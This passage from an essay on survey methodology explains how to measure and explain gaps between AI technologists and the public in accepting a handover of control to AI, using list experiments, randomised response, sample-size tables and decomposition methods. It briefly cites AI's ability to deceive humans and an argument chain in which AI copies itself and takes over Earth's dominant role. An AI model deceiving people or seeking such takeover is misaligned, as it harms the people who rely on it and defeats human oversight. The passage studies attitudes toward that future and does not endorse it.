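Both want a 4, so an ordinary survey would report that they agree. But the engineer gave a 4 to the hospital, where doctors could step in but rarely do, and the nurse wants more control than that. The analyst can replace each person's own answer with its position among that person's ratings of the cases. Three cases give seven possible positions: below the lowest, level with it, between it and the next, and so on up to above the highest. Positions, unlike raw numbers, can be compared across the two groups.

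This works only if people use the scale the same way for the cases as for themselves, and if both groups picture the same cases. An engineer who knows how hospital software works might see safeguards that a nurse does not, or the reverse. Concrete cases with few technical details make such differences less likely. Answers that put the three cases in a strange order are worth checking, because the respondent may have been careless or may mean something else by "control".

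Statisticians have another test, which needs no extra cases. It looks for questions that people with the same underlying attitude answer differently because of the group they belong to. To test the word "replace", the analyst compares researchers and members of the public who gave similar answers to all the other questions about acceptance. If 50 per cent of these researchers but only 30 per cent of the public group accept a future in which AI "replaces" humans, the word is probably responsible. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of such methods, cautions that a flagged question is not necessarily biased and that someone has to read it and work out why the groups answer it differently. The test also needs some questions that work the same way in both groups. Without them, the analyst cannot tell whether the groups interpret the wording differently or hold different attitudes.

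### Getting honest answers

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) argues that people distort their answers only if they have somebody in mind, think that person could learn the answer, believe they know which answer that person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. An AI company employee might have in mind an employer, or friends who favour handover, and the employer and friends could influence the answer in opposite directions.

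The simplest way to protect respondents is to make sure nobody can learn how any of them answered. An independent team, rather than the company, should collect the replies. It should store no names or network addresses, and it should use broad categories for job, age and education, since "safety researcher, aged 25 to 30, with a doctorate in philosophy" may describe only one person. It should also promise not to publish figures for any group smaller than, say, 50.

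If the team suspects that people will still lie, it can run a list experiment:

1. It splits the respondents at random into two halves.
2. One half reads four harmless statements, such as "I would ride in a car that drives itself", and reports how many they agree with, but not which.
3. The other half reads the same four and a fifth: "I would accept a future in which an AI has the final say over how society is run."
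4. The team subtracts the first half's average from the second half's.

Suppose each half has 500 people, and those shown four statements agree with 1.90 of them on average, while those shown five agree with 2.05. The extra 0.15 can only come from the fifth statement, so researchers can estimate that about 15 per cent accept such a future without learning any individual's view.

*Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) notes, however, that anyone who agrees with all five statements reveals their answer to the sensitive one. Blair and colleagues repeat advice from the method's inventor, Judith Droitcour Miller. The list should include one statement that almost everybody accepts, one that almost everybody rejects, and pairs in which people who agree with one statement tend to reject the other, so that few people agree with none or all of them. In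 newer versions without a list, half the sample answers a harmless question with a number, and the other half answers the same question but adds one if the sensitive statement applies to them, so there is no maximum to reach.

Some people lie even in a list experiment, and the simple subtraction does not account for this. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) proposes a method for estimating how often they lie, provided the survey includes at least three harmless questions.

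Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The two methods gave similar figures for how many people had received money from a party or politician, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher figure for how many had voted a certain way because of it. People admitted receiving the money but concealed its effect on their vote. By the same logic, an employee may readily say that a handover is coming but keep quiet about welcoming it, so the preference questions need more protection than the forecast questions.

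A list experiment is much less precise than a direct question. In the example above, the 15 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 27 per cent. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about two points. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is closer to the truth on average only if people misreport by more than 5.5 points, and it can reliably detect misreporting only above 16 points. Blair and colleagues also collected 264 list experiments on subjects where researchers had expected misreporting, and typically found less than 10 points of it.

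The team can recover some precision by giving each respondent two lists, with the sensitive statement in only one of them, which reduces uncertainty as much as doubling the sample would. Another method, from *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013), starts with a direct question and uses the list experiment only for people who answer no. Blair and colleagues report that this cut the variance by 12 to 50 per cent in the 2013 paper's applications.

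EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for social scientists, covers another way to hide answers, called randomised response. In one form, each respondent privately rolls a die, then answers yes on a one, no on a six, and truthfully on anything else. If 25 per cent say yes, 16.7 points of that come from people who rolled a one. The other 8.3 points come from the two-thirds who answered truthfully, so 12.5 per cent of them hold the view. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about four points. Some people who roll a one may say no anyway because they dislike saying yes to AI rule, which lowers the estimate.

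### How many answers are enough

For a direct question, the number of answers needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true shares who accept. The 7.85 comes from two conventions: a 5 per cent risk of finding a gap that isn't there, and an 80 per cent chance of finding one that is.

| True shares in the two groups | Answers per group | Invitations per group at a 15% response rate |
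|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 7,600 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 2,900 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 4,600 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 1,300 |
| 30% and 40% | 350 | 2,400 |

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). To distinguish a 5 per cent share of company staff from a 10 per cent share, a team would have to invite more than half that number of people, which is feasible across several companies. At the London survey's 5 per cent completion rate, it would need about 8,600 invitations, and the companies would start to run out of staff to invite.

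The public sample should be larger than the table suggests, because weighting reduces precision. The AP-NORC poll's 2,140 interviews gave a margin of error of 2.9 points, the same as a simple random sample of about 1,140. At that ratio, matching the precision of a simple random sample of 430 would take about 800 interviews.

A list experiment comparing technologists with the public needs four sets of people, because each group has to be split in half. If the answers have a variance of 1, a reasonable guess for a list of four or five items, detecting a ten-point gap takes about 3,100 people per set. That means about 6,300 technologists and, at a 15 per cent response rate, some 42,000 invitations, roughly the staff of eight companies the size of Anthropic. With the average variance that Blair and colleagues found for the harmless items, about 0.75, the figure falls to about 2,600 per set. That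 is still out of reach for a survey of company staff, even with two lists per person, which would halve the number.

There are enough published researchers for a weaker test. A list experiment with all 2,778 of Grace and colleagues' respondents and an equal number of the public could have detected a gap of about 15 points. The die method needs only about 690 people per group to distinguish 10 per cent from 20 per cent, so it suits company staff better if they can be persuaded to follow the rules. The sensible plan for most teams is to ask everyone a direct question with strong privacy, use the die method with a random half of the technologists, and run a list experiment only with the public.

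Even with large samples, making many comparisons can mislead a team. Comparing the public with each of three other groups, on three futures and three kinds of question, makes 27 comparisons. If no real differences existed, one or two would probably appear significant by chance. The team should publish in advance which comparison it will treat as decisive. A good candidate would be the comparison between company staff and the educated comparison group on the handover item in the free choice question.

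### Judging someone else's survey

Most readers will learn about this subject from a headline about someone else's survey, and these questions help them decide how much weight to give it.

- **Where did the names come from?** A sample of signatories, subscribers or event guests measures the people who chose to be there.
- **How many people were invited, and how many finished?** A report that gives only the number of respondents is hiding the more important figure, or has never worked it out.
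- **What did the invitation mention, and who paid?** Complaints like those in Scientific American are worth checking against the questionnaire, but they don't refute a result by themselves.
- **Did both groups get the same wording, options and time of year?** A change as small as a list of ranges in place of a blank box can move the answers.
- **Does the question describe a future?** A phrase like "run by superintelligent AI" leaves respondents to invent the rest.
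- **What was the alternative?** It could have been human control, extinction or nothing at all.
- **Does the headline match the kind of question?** "Experts believe AI will take over" and "experts want AI to take over" need different evidence.
- **Which technologists?** The report should give separate figures for researchers, company staff, safety workers and executives.
- **Has anyone checked that the key words mean the same to both groups?** Few surveys have, so a small gap on an item about "control" deserves little trust.
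- **Is the gap larger than the noise?** For two groups of 430, a gap of five points is about the smallest that is worth a headline when few people accept the outcome. When about a third of each group do, the gap has to be nearer nine.
- **Can anyone read the full questionnaire?** Without the order of the questions, a reader can't know what respondents had just been thinking about.

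## Explaining a measured gap

If a survey found that AI company staff accept succession more often than the public does, the result would not show why. The staff might include a larger share of men, expect different outcomes from AI, or want different ones. Their attitudes might also have formed before they took the job or because of it.

### Who is in each group

Suppose that 12 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women accept succession, and that these rates are the same among technologists and the public. In a group that is 80 per cent men, 10.4 per cent would accept it (0.80 × 12 + 0.20 × 4). In a group that is 49 per cent men, like the adult population, 7.9 per cent would. The measured gap would be 2.5 points even though working in AI had no effect on anyone's view.

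Some groups of technologists are about 80 per cent men. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that men make up 72 per cent of leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, and more than 80 per cent in Brazil, South Korea and Japan. The journalist Josie Cox reports that women made up 18 per cent of Americans hired in 2025 as "Member of Technical Staff", a title that AI companies often give their engineers and researchers.

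The standard tool for separating the make-up of groups from their attitudes comes from the study of death rates. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a method in 1955 for working out how much of the difference between two populations' rates comes from differences in, say, age. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately did something similar for wages, using regression. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, show that the methods give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, the traits are categories and the regression is an ordinary linear one. In Kitagawa's version, the gap between technologists (group 1) and the public (group 2) is

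gap = Σ (*s*₁ − *s*₂) × (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/2 + Σ (*r*₁ − *r*₂) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2

*s* is the share of a group in a category, such as men, *r* is the share of those people who accept succession, and Σ means the sum over the categories. The first sum is the part of the gap due to the groups' different make-up, often called the explained part. The second is the unexplained part, which comes from people of the same sex answering differently in the two groups.

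Kitagawa averaged the two groups' rates, but an analyst can also use one group's rates throughout. The analyst can use the public's rates to estimate how many more of the public would accept succession if 80 per cent of them were men, or the technologists' rates to estimate how many fewer technologists would accept it if only 49 per cent of them were men. In the invented cases below, the public's rates are always 12 per cent for men and 4 per cent for women.

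| Technologists who accept | Total gap | Due to make-up, at the public's rates | Due to make-up, at the technologists' rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of men, 4% of women | 2.5 points | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% of men, 6% of women | 9.3 points | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 10% of men, 14% of women | 2.9 points | 2.5 | −1.2 |

Based on the public's rates, the extra men appear to explain nearly the whole gap in the last row. Based on the technologists' rates, they appear to reduce it, because women technologists are more accepting than the men.

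Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found such reversals when they compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of a patient database. With linear regression, switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part of the decomposition in 27 subsets, though only two of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The most complex model they tried produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. They advise analysts to report both versions, and better software does not remove the need to do so.

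The higher share of men among technologists cannot alone explain a large gap. That share is 31 percentage points higher than the public's, so men would have to be about 32 points more accepting than women to produce a ten-point gap. On optimism, Pew's 2024 surveys found experts 39 points more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country. The higher share of men among the experts accounts for between 2.5 and 6.8 of those points, depending on whether the calculation uses the experts' or the public's rates.

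### The other traits

The analyst should also adjust for age, education, religion, politics and place. In a Blue Rose Research survey of 6,594 people in March 2026, 47 per cent of those aged 18 to 34 were optimistic about AI's development, compared with 41 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Among white respondents, 46 per cent of graduates and 41 per cent of non-graduates were optimistic. If nearly all technologists and about four in ten of the public have degrees, a five-point difference between graduates and non-graduates would add about three points to the gap.

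Religion probably matters more for views on succession than for views on most questions about technology, since many believers think humans have a special place in creation. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites research on Polish university students in which strongly religious students seemed more likely to fear AI. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter on the 2018 US national survey, links support for developing AI to having no religion and to being a Democrat rather than a Republican.

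Politics may affect answers about AI in government in the opposite direction from answers about AI development. In the Haskins survey of young voters, conservatives were more willing than other respondents to let AI control public policy. An analyst who adjusted for politics using answers about AI development could therefore shift the gap in the wrong direction. The adjustment has to use answers to the handover question itself.

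It is hard to adjust for where people live, because many AI company staff live around San Francisco and a national sample includes few people from that area. A separate sample of people there who work outside AI would show whether the city's culture or the industry's better explains the gap.

Adjusting for every trait at once requires a lot of data. Two sexes, four age bands, four levels of education and three categories each for religion, politics and place make 864 combinations. That is more than the 800 or so public interviews that a direct question might need, so some combinations would have no one in them. Regression avoids this problem by assuming that each trait has much the same effect in everyone, which may be false. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) compares how often men and women use generative AI. Among people who named mental health as a risk of AI, 23.5 per cent of men and 11.6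 per cent of women used it frequently. Among people who named the loss of human agency, the figures were 11.0 and 10.5 per cent, so a single adjustment for sex would be wrong for both groups.

Doctorates cause a similar problem. If 2 per cent of the public have one, a public sample of 800 contains about 16 doctorate holders, too few to compare with hundreds of AI researchers. The survey design already includes a sample of educated professionals outside AI, which solves this.

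The adjustment should leave out traits that are part of being a technologist, such as programming experience or using AI all day. Adjusting for them would remove some of the difference that the survey was meant to measure.

It is also a mistake to treat the unexplained part of the gap as the effect of working in AI. Oaxaca read the unexplained part as a measure of discrimination in his 1973 wage study, but here it contains every difference that the survey did not record, such as a childhood love of science fiction. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method has the practical advantage of needing only the proportions in each category, not individual answers. A company could release those proportions without exposing its staff, provided the categories were large enough.

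### Beliefs and values

Two people with the same background can disagree about handover because they expect different results or because they value the same results differently. In a simple model, a person accepts handover if

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*B* > *S*

where *p* is the chance that it goes well, *G* and *B* are the values of the good and bad results, and *S* is the value of keeping control. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of success that a person would accept: *p* has to exceed (*S* − *B*) / (*G* − *B*). With *G* = 100, *B* = −100 and *S* = 50, the threshold is 150/200, or 0.75.

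| Person | *p* | *S* | Value of handover | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.8 | 50 | 60 | Accepts |
| Teacher | 0.4 | 50 | −20 | Refuses |
| Engineer's colleague | 0.8 | 70 | 60 | Refuses |

The engineer and the teacher have the same values but differ on how likely success is, while the colleague shares the engineer's estimate but values human control more. A survey that recorded only their answers would group the teacher and the colleague as opponents of handover, although the colleague would be much easier to persuade. The colleague's threshold is 0.85, so slightly stronger evidence that AI was safe would be enough, while the teacher's estimate of *p* would have to nearly double. Someone who values human control above even the best handover (*S* > *G*) would refuse even if success were certain.

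What looks like a value may also contain a belief. The engineer's rating of 50 for keeping control depends on how likely the engineer thinks people are to keep it. Suppose the engineer rates a future safely under human control at 80 and a failed attempt to keep control at −100. A rating of 50 then implies about an 83 per cent chance of success. If the engineer came to think the chance was only 60 per cent, the rating would fall to 8 and the threshold for accepting handover would fall from 0.75 to 0.54. The engineer would become much more accepting without any change in values. The same arithmetic underlies the resigned employee's position.

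Whether people accept succession can also depend on their beliefs about AI consciousness. Take someone who values keeping control at 50, and a civilisation of AI successors at 100 if they have experiences and −100 if they do not. If this person is sure that everything else would go well, succession is worth 80 to them at a 90 per cent chance of experience, and 50 at a 75 per cent chance. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would ever have subjective experience at roughly 90 per cent, and the median member of the public put it at roughly 75 per cent. A difference of that size could change the answers of people close to the threshold, but not of people far from it. The public's beliefs can also change between surveys. The Sentience Institute's survey, whose results appear in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues,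 2024), could track this because it repeats its questions over time with a nationally representative sample.

Disagreements about facts and values are easy to confuse in speech as well. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, and one chain, which six speakers used, ends with AI as a successor species:

1. AI reaches or exceeds human ability in broad domains.
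2. Humans no longer have a necessary role and become a bottleneck.
3. AI can copy itself and operate independently, or is simply the next stage of development.
4. AI takes over the dominant role on Earth and leaves humans marginal or obsolete.

The paper classifies this chain as pessimistic, but Richard Sutton, who welcomes succession, would probably accept most of it. Every step is a forecast, so Sutton and a pessimist horrified by succession would probably give similar answers to a questionnaire that asked only about the steps.

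To estimate how much of the gap comes from beliefs and how much from values, the analyst can ask each respondent for all four quantities and then swap some of them between the groups. In another invented example, 25 per cent of technologists and 8 per cent of the public accept handover. The analyst keeps each member of the public's values but replaces their beliefs with those of a randomly chosen technologist. If 20 per cent of the public would then accept handover, beliefs account for 12 of the 17 points and values for the other five. Giving technologists the public's beliefs might produce a different split, so here too the analyst should report the results of both swaps.

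This calculation treats people as more consistent than they are. Few respondents have a settled number for the value of self-government, and some think people have a right to govern themselves whatever the results. A useful check is to ask everyone to assume that handover will go well. If the public still refuses much more often than technologists, the difference probably lies in values, or in how each group pictures handover.

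Teslo offers an explanation of the second kind for the Blue Rose results. Teslo thinks visions of an AI utopia appeal to people at first but lose their appeal once people consider what daily life would be like. If so, part of the gap would arise because technologists are judging a vague *G* while everyone else is judging a concrete one. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the same detailed description of an ordinary day under AI rule and seeing whether technologists' ratings fall.

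### Choosing the work or being changed by it

If differences in make-up explain little of the gap and technologists really do value AI successors more than other people, then either people with that view choose to work in AI or the work leads them to it. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right.

In many studies, economics students behave more selfishly than others, and economists have likewise asked whether selfish people choose economics or economics makes people selfish. At the University of Zurich, every student decides each semester whether to give money to two social funds, and Frey and Meier (2003) followed these decisions over five semesters. Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, did the same with donations at the University of Washington. Both studies found strong evidence of selection, in that students who chose economics already gave less. But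 Bauman and Rose also found that economics courses reduced giving among students majoring in other subjects, though not among economics majors.

If AI companies resemble those departments, most of the researchers would arrive with their views already formed, and the work would change the views of the lawyers, recruiters and policy staff who had thought little about AI before. This is only a guess from a different setting, and giving a few francs or dollars to a fund matters much less than one's view of humanity's future. Still, it is a reason to record each employee's role and how interested they were in AI before joining.

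Comparing new staff with old staff at one moment would not settle the question. Suppose a company hires 100 people, 16 of whom accept handover. Three years later 25 have left, none of them among the 16. Now 16 of the remaining 75, or 21 per cent, accept handover, although nobody has changed their mind. The old hands may also have joined when the company attracted a different kind of person. Four sets of data would separate these possibilities:

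- **The same employees every year,** including those who leave, since people may quit because they disagree.
- **New entrants before their first day,** in each year's intake, to show what views people bring with them.
- **People who turned down an offer,** who were qualified for the same work but never did it.
- **Comparable professionals outside AI,** surveyed in the same years, because everyone's views may be changing.

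Suppose 16 per cent of new entrants accept handover when they join, and 19 per cent of the same people do two years later. Among outside professionals, acceptance rises from 8 to 10 per cent over the same period. The eight-point gap at the start reflects who chose the work. Acceptance rose by three points among the staff and two among the outsiders, so the job itself accounts for about one point, if the staff would otherwise have changed as much as the outsiders did. Over a longer period, the analyst can apply the decomposition to the same people's answers from year to year, using the method in Kröger (2021), *Extending the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition approach to panel data*.

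Repeated surveys could also show whether beliefs follow values. An employee who enjoys building AI has a motive to think it will go well, so a high *p* may partly result from taking the job. If people's estimates of *p* rise soon after they join and their values stay the same, then in the model, the whole change would come from beliefs, but those beliefs may not have come from evidence.

### Scientists and the public on other technologies

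Experts and the public have disagreed widely about earlier technologies. In 2015 the Pew Research Center compared the views of American adults with those of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and found gaps of ten points or more on 11 of 13 questions. The figures below come from that comparison and from Pew's *An elaboration of the findings in the AAAS member survey*.

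| Opinion | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified food is generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% |
| Favour using animals in research | 89% | 47% |
| Favour building more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% |
| Favour more offshore drilling | 32% | 52% |

Scientists were 20 points more favourable than the public to nuclear power but 20 points less favourable to offshore drilling, so general enthusiasm for technology cannot explain both gaps. The largest gap was over whether a food is safe, a question of fact. The next largest was over whether people may use animals for research, a question that depends heavily on values and in which many scientists have a professional interest. A large gap between technologists and the public over handover would therefore not be unusual, and its size would not show whether disagreement about facts or about values had caused it.

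The association's members work in every field of science, and most do not build any of these technologies. They are more like the educated professionals in the proposed comparison group than like AI company staff, whose counterparts would be plant breeders or nuclear engineers.

### Whether explaining the facts narrows a gap

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* combined 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts had more favourable attitudes to science, but the correlation was small. This is only weak support for the idea, often assumed by people who build a technology, that the public would agree with them if it knew more. Even a correlation of 0.1 would mean that knowledge accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in attitudes, and some of that would arise because people who like science learn more about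 it. The correlation varied little between cultures and more between areas of science, so a result for one technology may not hold for AI.

The Rutgers survey showed that using AI more has not made Americans want to hand it decisions. Learning more about AI could even make them less accepting. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute tested Americans on what AI can do, and just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive humans. Someone who learns that an AI can deceive people has a reason to lower their estimate of *p*. The Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied raised the audience's estimates of the risk, which were already far above those of AI researchers. Soares was arguing a case, but a neutral account of AI would also have to include some of the same dangers.

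A better test would give a random half of the public a short explanation that both supporters and opponents of handover had checked for accuracy. Researchers would then ask everyone for their estimate of *p* and whether they accept handover, because an explanation can change the estimate without changing the decision. If the teacher in the earlier table read it and raised *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, the gap between the teacher's and the engineer's estimates would halve, but the teacher would still refuse because 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.75.
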